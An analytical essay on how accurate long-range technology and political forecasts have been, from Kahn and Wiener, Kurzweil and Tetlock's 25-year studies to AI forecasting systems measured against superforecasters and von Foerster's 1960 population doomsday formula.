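The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener in 1967. It lists one hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from industry and universities judge all of them.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that about 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning that judges gave them an average rating of 2 or lower on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good prediction that had come true, a 3 one that might still come true, a 4 one that was wrong, and a 5 one that made the judge wonder what the forecasters had been thinking.

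This scale mixes whether a prediction came true with how impressive it was. Suppose seven of eight judges think an innovation has arrived and rate it 2, while the eighth thinks it hasn't and rates it 3. The average is 2.125, so the forecast fails. If one of the seven had been impressed enough to rate it 1, it would have passed. Some of the failures may therefore be forecasts that most of the judges thought had come true.

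The judges gave their best ratings to cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to the home, and the many uses of lasers. They gave their worst ratings to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap ground-based defences against ballistic missiles.

Muehlhauser accepted Albright's scores and asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates, which might mean only that they thought most of the items had a good chance of happening. But they also gave a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have accepted even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". The upper end of that range is odds of 5 to 1, or a probability of about 83%. If they meant the upper end, they should have given every item on the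 main list a higher probability than that.

On this reading, they were far too confident. If they gave each of the hundred a probability of 0.9, their Brier score was 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 0.5 every time. Even with 0.65 on every item, they would have scored about 0.29.

Overconfident forecasts may still be informative. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky thinks people often get 40–50% of their interesting long-range predictions right and look foolish only because they sounded so sure. A reader in 1967 who ignored the stated confidence might have found Kahn and Wiener's list of a hundred predictions useful. We can't tell how useful without knowing how many of them an ordinary engineer would also have predicted.

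### Kurzweil's predictions, scored five ways

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has made more checkable predictions than almost any other futurist, and claims that 86% of them were right. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong asked volunteers to rate the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book. He did the same for the book's predictions for 2019 in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020). The programmer Dan Luu later reworked the 2019 ratings and scored another list himself.

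| Predictions | Judge | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 predictions | Kurzweil | Correct, or off by a year or two | 86% right |
| 172 for 2009 | Armstrong and volunteers | Share of all ratings | "True" or "weakly true" about as common as "false" or "weakly false" |
| 105 for 2019 | Volunteers | Share of all ratings | 12% "true", 52% "false" |
| The same 105 | Luu, from the volunteers' ratings | Average rating rounds to "true" | 3% right |
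| 59 from a Wikipedia list | Luu | True as written | 7% right |

The 86% and 7% figures come from different sets of predictions. Luu used a Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited to support the higher figure. Even so, it's hard to believe that both figures fairly describe Kurzweil's record. Armstrong concluded from the 2009 predictions that Kurzweil was an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

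For 2019, Luu objects to adding up all the ratings, because the volunteers chose which statements to rate. He prefers to average the ratings for each statement, which is reasonable but pushes results towards the middle of the scale. If two volunteers rate a statement 1, for "true", and a third rates it 3, for "cannot decide", the average is 1.67, which rounds to "weakly true". Averaging has the same effect at the other end of the scale, where only 32 of the 105 statements (30%) count as "false", although 52% of the individual ratings were "false". His 3% is therefore the share of predictions that nearly every rater called true, and it probably understates how many came true.

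The 2009 totals depend heavily on Armstrong's opinions, because he rated all 172 predictions and only one other person rated more than half of them.

In Luu's sample, Kurzweil's successful predictions were unremarkable, such as the widespread use of cochlear implants by 2019, and his bold ones failed. This weakens the defense, sometimes made for Kurzweil, that even a low hit rate is impressive for such bold claims. In 2001, he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu found that the actual annual gain at the time was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, so Kurzweil had extrapolated from an exaggerated rate.

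### "Fine" or hopeless?

Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted a test that did not select people for having been right. He chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for their stories, and asked the consultancy Arb to score predictions from their non-fiction. This is better than choosing people famous for their predictions, but it may still select for accuracy, because readers may have stopped buying books by writers whose imagined futures soon looked implausible.

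Arb's researchers gathered 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and searched them for predictions. They marked each prediction as right or wrong, or put it in a third category for ambiguous predictions and near misses. Most predictions had no date, so the researchers usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky calculated the first hit rate, and the second counts every ambiguous prediction and near miss as a failure.

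| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without these | Hit rate with these as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky thought Asimov's record was impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad, and concluded that overall they did "fine". He gave weight to how surprising the successes were. In 1964, for example, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would read documents and books on their phone screens. That year he also predicted, wrongly, that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road.

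The researchers rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something no trend pointed to. On predictions rated 4 or 5, leaving out the unclear ones, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. Clarke did better on these than on his easier predictions. That may be luck, or it may mean that people can't reliably judge decades later how hard a prediction once was.

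Luu reached a much harsher conclusion about futurists in general. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Those who had made enough clear predictions to score had success rates ranging from 3%, for the physicist Michio Kaku, to 10%, for the business writer Patrick Dixon. Luu scores predictions exactly as written, counts near misses as misses, and excludes claims that something "may" happen because nothing could prove them wrong.

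Luu accuses Karnofsky of judging the predictions too generously. One passage that Arb's researchers marked as right only asks a series of questions about how computers might affect professional sport. Others say only that a problem people had already noticed would become more noticeable. Luu would have left some of these passages unscored and marked others wrong. But he grants that the three novelists would still do significantly better than the futurists he reviewed, even if near misses counted as wrong.

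One forecaster's results in Luu's essay show how much the scoring rule matters. In 2004, the programmer Steve Yegge made nine scorable predictions, mostly about the next five to ten years. Luu gives him 4.5 out of 9 (50%) for the predictions as written, but 7 or 8 out of 9 (78% to 89%) if he gets credit for being right about the general direction. Futurists often give themselves that credit when they grade their own predictions.

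The stricter rule suits readers who want to know when something will happen, since a forecast that comes true ten years late may be useless to them, and the looser one suits those who only want to know what to prepare for. Neither hit rate shows whether the forecasters beat a baseline. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his public bets, but Luu explains that Caplan mostly bets against other people's unrealistic claims. Rejecting such claims takes good judgement, but it wouldn't have helped anyone predict a new technology such as the smartphone.

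### Did Heinlein foresee space travel?

In 1949, Heinlein wrote that we would have space travel "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb's researchers marked the prediction wrong, even though Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961.

They took "space travel" to mean trips for ordinary people because the passage comes from a discussion of an elderly aunt who has retired to the Moon for her health. By 1999, only about 400 people had been to space, nearly all of them professional astronauts. A reader objected that the sentence itself doesn't mention mass travel, and that predicting any space travel eight years before the first satellite was an achievement.

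Both readings are defensible, and neither is obviously stricter. Scoring predictions exactly as written usually lowers a futurist's score, but here it would turn a failure into a success. A scorer could also refuse to judge the sentence because it is too vague.

The scorers were more generous with another of Heinlein's predictions, that a continent-wide radar network with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, and marked it right partly because planes have autopilots. The same reader pointed out that Heinlein seemed to mean a central computer flying every plane. The researchers agreed to change the verdict to "ambiguous", but the reader still thought it was wrong.

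Heinlein has 60 clear verdicts in the table, so changing one from wrong to right raises his hit rate by less than two percentage points, but a scorer who consistently leans one way can change it substantially. Arb offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell they got corrected, which should catch careless errors but helps less when two careful people disagree about what a sentence means.

### Scoring with language models

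Reading and scoring thousands of old predictions is expensive, so researchers have begun to try using language models. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer describes a pilot at Sage, a forecasting organisation. He asked o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, to extract the technology predictions from a newspaper article by Asimov and score them on Arb's scale.

Human readers had found 14 predictions in the article, and o1 found 10 of them. It gave 7 of those 10 the same score as the humans did. Spicer thinks o1 missed two of the other four because it had merged them with similar predictions, and the other two because it had classified them as unrelated to technology. The number of predictions o1 found in the same text also varied between runs, from 12 to 17.

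Spicer checked the model only against Arb's scores, after adjusting his instructions several times to bring its scores closer to Arb's. The sample of ten predictions was also very small, so a match on 7 is compatible with a true rate of agreement anywhere between about 35% and 93%. Arb had already published its scores, so some of them may have been in the model's training data.

Agreement with Arb doesn't guarantee accuracy, as the example of Heinlein's aircraft shows. A better check would be to have several people score the same predictions independently, and then measure whether the model disagrees with them more than they disagree with one another. Another check would be to give the model each prediction in one session and its opposite in another. If it called 50% of the predictions true and 70% of their opposites true, it would be too willing to agree.

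Even a perfect automated scorer would have saved at most about three of the roughly eight person-weeks that Arb's project took. The other five went on finding and collecting the texts, which Spicer did not try to automate.

### Which forecasts did better

Comparisons within one set of forecasts are more trustworthy than overall hit rates, because the same judges apply the same rule to the groups being compared. The largest such effort began as a study that Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consulting firm, did for the US Defense Department. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) used that work to compare forecasts on nine attributes in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy.

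Forecasters who extrapolated numbers were better at predicting when something would happen, as New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) also notes in its account of Mullins's study. Experts more accurately predicted whether it would happen. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too early as too late, so Kurzweil's tendency to predict events too early does not hold for forecasters in general.

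In 2018 Mullins carried out a second study, commissioned by Muehlhauser and limited to long-range forecasts. Muehlhauser found it hard to learn from as well, and was not convinced by the random guessing that both studies used as a comparison. Karnofsky reports overall accuracy of 76% in one of the retrospective studies that Muehlhauser collected and 37% in another, but he had read only the abstracts and didn't know how hard the forecasts were.

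In several of these studies, forecasts about computing were the most accurate. Albright's judges rated about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication as correct, far more than in any of the other eight fields, which included health, transport and aerospace. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but their data did not explain why. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, two US Army researchers, scored forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They judged the forecasts quite accurate overall, and found that those about gathering and processing information were much better than those about physical effects, such as the effects of weapons.

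A likely explanation is that the cost of computing fell steadily for decades, and cheaper chips made many different products possible. No comparable trend was bringing human hibernation closer. But focusing on computing did not guarantee accuracy, since Kurzweil and Dixon both wrote a great deal about computers and did badly.

Luu thinks the difference is knowledge of the subject. The best predictions he found were in Microsoft memos from the 1990s, whose writers understood the technology in detail and foresaw that the web browser would become a platform for other software. But he chose these examples from memory, so he may have picked predictions that were right by luck. He also notes that a later Microsoft chief executive, Steve Ballmer, had equally good information but said the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market.

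Forecasters have also been better at predicting what a technology will be able to do than how people will use it. Dixon correctly predicted in 1998 that telephone lines would become cheaper, and concluded that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005. He also expected mobile phones to spread quickly, but didn't foresee that they would make the extra lines unnecessary.

Arb's data show the same pattern. Across the three novelists, 110 of 216 clear predictions about technical capabilities came true (51%), compared with 61 of 173 about how technology would affect the economy or culture (35%). Clarke made most of the predictions, but each writer was more accurate about capabilities than about effects. The same gap would matter for forecasts of greater-than-human intelligence, because people mostly want to know what its effects will be after it arrives.

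## How fast does accuracy fall with time, and do better forecasters see further?

Arb and Luu could count hits and misses. But measuring how quickly accuracy falls the further ahead people forecast requires forecasters who give probabilities and dates, and a researcher willing to wait for the outcomes. Philip Tetlock has run most such studies.

He began the first in the 1980s and published it as *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected more than 80,000 probabilities from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most of the questions concerned events one to five years away, such as a change of leader or a rise in unemployment. The experts had trouble beating a rule that extended past frequencies, and specialists did little better than experts from other fields.

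Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the book didn't show that experts predict no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, although reviewers often summed it up that way. The book also had no data on whether forecasting more than five years ahead is futile.

Tetlock is partly responsible for the confusion, because he and Dan Gardner wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the accuracy of his experts had "declined toward chance five years out". Tarsney suggests in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* that this may be too pessimistic a reading of Tetlock's own data, in which accuracy fell towards chance but stayed significantly above it.

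The experts' style of thinking mattered more than their credentials. Tetlock's "foxes", who combined many ideas and doubted their own conclusions, forecast more accurately than his "hedgehogs", who explained everything with one big theory. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts within their own specialties. Extra knowledge apparently made them more confident but not more accurate.

### Sixty days or three hundred

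From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, a team in a tournament organised by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events. Each year the project picked out the most accurate 2% and called them superforecasters.

A 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could separate events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

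Muehlhauser published a chart from one of the project's internal reports that covers forecasts made slightly further ahead. It measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters scored close to 0.5. Superforecasters scored well above that, and did about as well as they did at 125 days. Muehlhauser thought this was compatible with superforecasters' accuracy falling fairly slowly over longer periods, but the project had no data to test that.

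Some of the improvement near the deadline comes from the wording of the questions. Suppose a minister has a 50% chance of resigning within a year, and the risk is the same every day. A forecaster who says 50% at the start scores 0.25 on the Brier measure. If the minister is still in office with a month to go, the remaining risk is 1 − 0.5^(1/12), or about 6%, and a forecaster who says 6% will score about 0.05 on average. The score improves because the minister has less time left in which to resign, not because the forecaster has become better at predicting resignations.

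It is also unclear how the comparison between 60 and 300 days applies to longer periods. Superforecasters might see five times as far ahead as ordinary forecasters, or 240 days further. In a chaotic system, a better starting measurement adds a fixed amount of time to the forecast. If superforecasters' advantage works like that, it adds eight months, which hardly matters for a question about 2050. If the advantage multiplies, superforecasters might see 25 years ahead on a slow-moving subject where ordinary forecasters can see five. Nobody has compared the two groups over long enough periods to tell.

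### Twenty-five years ahead

The best evidence on longer periods comes from a side project of Tetlock's first study. In 1988 he asked 13 forecasters how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he put similar questions to 34 forecasters, and also asked whether secession or a dispute with a neighbour would change various countries' borders. Tetlock and his colleagues could score the last of these forecasts in 2022.

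Forecasters counted as experts if they had worked on the subject professionally. The others were well-educated generalists. The table gives average Brier scores. The base-rate rule assigns every country a probability equal to the frequency with which changes actually occurred. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance, so the rule is hard to beat.

| Subject | Years ahead | Base-rate rule | "No change" | Generalists | Experts |
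|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At 25 years, the nuclear experts' error was half that of the base-rate rule, so their prediction horizon on this subject was longer than 25 years. The border experts did no better than generalists, and by 25 years neither group was much more accurate than the rule.

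Errors rise in every column as the forecast period lengthens, including the columns for the two rules, partly because more changes happen in 25 years than in five. The AUC figures in a follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, better show how much foresight the forecasters lost. Between 5 and 25 years, the nuclear experts' AUC fell only from 0.98 to 0.97, and the generalists' from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

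These remarkable figures rest on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. On average, the experts gave each of them a probability of 71% to 75% over 25 years, and the generalists gave 51% to 54%. The significance tests treat every combination of country and period as a separate case, although forecasts for Pakistan over 10 and 25 years are nearly the same evidence. The study also had only four nuclear experts in 1988 and eleven in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge all this, and say that the study had the advantage of "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

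They also fitted curves to the scores to estimate accuracy over longer periods. On these curves, border forecasters' Brier scores reach 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, just after 50 years, while nuclear experts' scores are still lower, and so better, at 100 years. But the type of curve they chose eventually rises towards 1, the score of someone who is always certain and always wrong, whereas a sensible forecaster who knows nothing about a distant date will fall back on a base rate or on 50%. The 50-year figure may therefore reflect the choice of curve more than the forecasters' accuracy.

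### Why expertise helped with bombs but not borders

The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that expertise helps when the causes of an event are fairly regular. If they are very regular, everyone can predict the event, and if they are too irregular, nobody can.

Nuclear weapons seem to fall in between. A country needs certain materials and skills, which take years to acquire and are hard to hide completely. Tetlock and colleagues think a handful of questions may be enough to reproduce the experts' forecasts: whether the country has a weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is under threat, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions, attacks or economic help could make it stop. One expert wrote in 1997 that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away", and it tested a bomb nine years later.

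Borders change for many more reasons, and knowing why Ethiopia might break up does little to help an expert predict whether Canada will. Tetlock and colleagues also considered whether the experts had to work too fast to use what they knew, at about one country a minute, but the nuclear experts worked just as fast.

The experts were also better at dismissing false alarms. They gave Saudi Arabia a 6% chance of becoming a nuclear power within 25 years, while the generalists gave it 14%. For Taiwan, the experts said 1% and the generalists 7%. The political scientist Etel Solingen suspects that the generalists relied on a then-popular theory that states with dangerous neighbours eventually want their own bomb. If so, they paid too little attention to domestic politics and international pressure.

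### Lack of skill and lack of information

A forecast can fail because the forecaster used the evidence badly or because the evidence wasn't there. The Brier score helps to separate these, because it splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Calibration error measures the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Uncertainty equals *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated the events that happened from those that didn't.

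For the nuclear experts, averaged over all three periods, the sum is 0.002 + 0.078 − 0.046 = 0.034. The generalists' calibration error was nearly as small, at 0.003, but their resolution was only 0.023. Both groups knew how often countries acquire the bomb, but the experts knew more about which countries would. On borders, resolution was 0.033 for the experts and 0.038 for the generalists.

The base-rate rule's score equals the uncertainty term, so a forecaster beats the rule only while resolution is larger than calibration error. The prediction horizon is the time ahead at which the two become equal. Overconfident people reach this horizon early because their calibration error is large. Training can fix that error, but it can't create resolution when nothing observable today distinguishes the cases that will turn out differently.

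Some of the errors in the 25-year study came from a lack of skill at arithmetic. If the risk is constant and an event has a 10% chance of happening in five years, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their estimates too little for the longer periods. The nuclear experts came closest to the correct increase.

Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy most when they were forecasting 25 years ahead. A more elaborate method, designed to combine different pieces of knowledge, did better than a plain average at 5 and 10 years, but the plain average was slightly better at 25. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people's 25-year forecasts differed mostly because of random error, not because some people knew things the others didn't.

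The clearest case of missing information comes from forecasts about individual lives. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020), by Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues, describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child. The organisers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 facts about each family, collected before the child was ten. The teams also saw six outcomes for half the families when the child was 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted, and had to predict the same outcomes for other families.

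The teams used many machine-learning methods, but even the best predictions were poor. For grades and material hardship, they reduced the squared error by about 20% compared with predicting the average for every family, so a typical error was only about 11% smaller (1 − √0.8). For the other four outcomes, the reduction was about 5%. A simple model with four variables, three about the mother and one about the family when the child was nine, did nearly as well.

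The teams also tended to be wrong about the same families, whichever method they used. If some teams had been more skilful, they should have got many of these families right. So a much more intelligent analyst with the same files would probably have done little better. This limit comes from the files, though, and may not apply to prediction in general. The surveys may have missed something important, or the complex models may have needed many more families to learn from. Some events that affect a teenager's grades, such as a parent's sudden illness, also happen after the age of nine, so no survey up to that age could have recorded them.

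### AI systems against the best human forecasters

AI systems can read far more than a person, so they should do well when the information exists but is tedious to collect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* compares them with superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's regularly updated test. The best model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. The institute expected AI systems to match superforecasters in late 2026.

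They did so slightly early. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Earlier systems had done best on questions generated from data series such as share prices, where looking up past figures helps a lot.

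The result is weaker than it sounds because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems are being compared with human forecasts from two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute admits that its adjustment gets less reliable with time and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

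It's also unclear how much the market questions test, because forecasters see the current market price and could copy it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the forecasters with enough resolved questions had reliably beaten the price they saw. That includes Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters, who came closest.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a direct comparison. Ten of its best human forecasters, the Pros, answer the same questions as AI systems without either side seeing the other's answers. Metaculus then combines the forecasts of the ten best bots and compares them with the Pros' combined forecasts. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these scores:

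| Season | Bots' score against the Pros | Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The gap between the Pros and the bots had almost closed by 2026, although in the summer four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot. The bot team did worse as more bots were added, and a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

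AI systems have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament for the public. Bots can enter but can't win prizes (Metaculus, 2026). On 5 September 2026, an AI system won a seasonal Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times. CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) reports that only a bot called laertes finished ahead of the system from Mantic, a London company.

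A high place in the Cup is less impressive than the number of entrants suggests, because many entrants answer only a few questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but also 33rd of the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. A forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the competing AI companies, writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the Cups are more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests. In the stricter comparison with the Pros, the best AI systems and the best people are about level.

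A forecaster can win such a contest by being more accurate than its rivals, even if it isn't very accurate. Early in the summer Cup, Mantic gave the eventual winner of Colombia's presidential election about a 40% chance, when the consensus was about 30%. Mantic's forecast scored better, with a Brier score of 0.36 against 0.49 for the consensus, although it still implied that he would probably lose.

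### From weeks to decades

In the spring 2026 comparison, Metaculus asked about events between January and May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Over such short periods, most of the relevant information already exists somewhere. *Telling the Future* describes how Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Thorough reading will help much less with a question about 2050 if the answer depends on discoveries and decisions that nobody has made yet.

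Developers can test their systems on past events by giving them only the information available at the time. This works only for events after a model's training ended, so it can't test a forecast of 2015 made from 1990, because the model's training data already covers what happened. A fair test over decades would need a model trained only on older text, which would have less knowledge than today's models and might reason less well. The alternative is to wait decades for the results, and by then the systems will be long obsolete.

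Long-range planners also tend to ask what would follow if something happened, such as how employment would change if machines could do most office work. Such questions about causes are much harder to score, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in the Forecasting Research Institute's tests about a year earlier. Newer systems may have improved, but the institute was still working on a better test.

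A good forecasting record also gives little assurance of accuracy on events unlike those it covers. In 1997 Tetlock also asked his forecasters about nuclear war. The nuclear experts gave it a 5% chance within ten years and 11% within 25, while the generalists gave it 13% and 18%. No war occurred, so the experts have the better average Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the experts would have had the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73.

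## When do trends and models hold across a break with the past?

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula in *Science* that put the world's population at infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They had fitted it to 24 estimates of the population since the time of Christ:

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

*N* is the number of people in year *t*. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, so it doubles whenever the remaining time halves. In 1960 there were 67 years left. The next three doublings would take about 33, 17 and 8 years. Since each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into the 67 years.

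Von Foerster and his colleagues based the formula on the assumption that a larger human population would grow faster, because people can communicate and cooperate to overcome hazards. In most other species, crowding slows growth. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the population, the population becomes infinite at a definite date.

Mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* to call the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). But Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that the formula was more accurate in the 1960s and 1970s than conventional projections, which were repeatedly too low.

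The table compares the formula with what happened. Most of the actual figures come from the World Bank's *Population, Total for World* and *Population Growth for World*, and those for 2000 and 2020 come from *World Population (2024 and historical)* (2024). The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left.

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Growth rate by the formula | Actual growth rate |
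|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14.4% | 1.0% |

The population fell below the formula's prediction in about 1993, but its growth rate had fallen below the predicted rate some fifteen years earlier. The growth rate peaked in 1963, as Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* shows, while the formula predicted that it would keep rising. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". He was right about the total, but the population was growing by less than 2% a year, and the formula by then predicted 2.5%.

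The formula failed because people had fewer children. The World Bank's *Fertility Rate, Total for the World* gives 5.3 births per woman in 1963, and the figure is now about 2.2. For most of history, people had raised more children when they became better at producing food. In the twentieth century, as Condorcet had expected, they began to have fewer even as food production improved. *Doomsday Friday* (Pielke, 2026) links the change to higher incomes, more schooling and the move to cities.

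Von Foerster and his colleagues gave their doomsday date a margin of error of five and a half years. That margin covers errors in the population estimates, but only if the formula has the right form. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* shows that an exponent of 1.17 and a doomsday around 2100 also fit the old estimates reasonably well. In their 1960 article, von Foerster's group also claimed that Napoleon could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 30 years. Birchenall counters that an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated the growth that followed the invention of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

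*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) objects that von Foerster's article was partly a joke and that he never expected the catastrophe. That's fair, since the article says only what will happen if the population keeps growing as it had for two thousand years, and it proposes holding families to just over two children. But its authors defended the mathematics against critics, and later textbooks often repeated the formula at face value.

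A simpler forecast, that growth would stay at its 1963 record of 2.12% a year, would have been much more accurate for 2020. It would have given 10.5 billion people, which is a third too many, while the formula's figure is more than three times too high.

### The quantity about to peak

In the 1998 debate about Vinge's claim, the computer scientist Alexander Chislenko called the population formula the first of several false alarms. When population growth slowed, he wrote, people started plotting energy consumption. When that slowed, they turned to expansion into space, and then to computer memory and speed. He thought people pay most attention to whatever is "just about to peak", and that all of history then looks like a preparation for it. He had once calculated with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

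Many quantities follow an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then faster, then leveling off. They add the most per year halfway up the curve, so someone who looks for the most dramatic growth in the world will tend to pick quantities near their halfway point, just before they slow down.

But no one can use the remark to predict when a particular trend will end. Chislenko applied it to computing in 1998, and the cost of computing kept falling for decades. A reader who took his advice would have been wrong about the most important trend. The advice is a better reason to widen a forecast's range than to predict a peak.

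### One curve or several?

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson described the same long history as three periods of steady growth rather than a single accelerating curve, using estimates of world production over two million years. In rounded figures from his 2008 article, production doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years under industry.

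Farming therefore grew about 280 times as fast as hunting, and industry 60 times as fast as farming. If a fourth mode sped growth up by a factor in that range, production would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson also noticed that production had grown by a factor of a few hundred during each mode. A factor of 250 takes about eight doublings, or 120 years at the industrial pace, so a new mode might be due within the next century. He wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" this, which is appropriately cautious because the pattern includes only two transitions.

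David Roodman, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, returned to the accelerating curve in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) and added random shocks. In his model, a larger economy tends to grow faster, but the shocks push growth up or down. An invented example shows why such an economy's production becomes infinite in a finite time. Suppose each doubling of production raises the growth rate by half, and the first doubling takes 30 years. The next takes 20 years, the next 13.3, and infinitely many doublings take 30 / (1 − ⅔) = 90 years in total.

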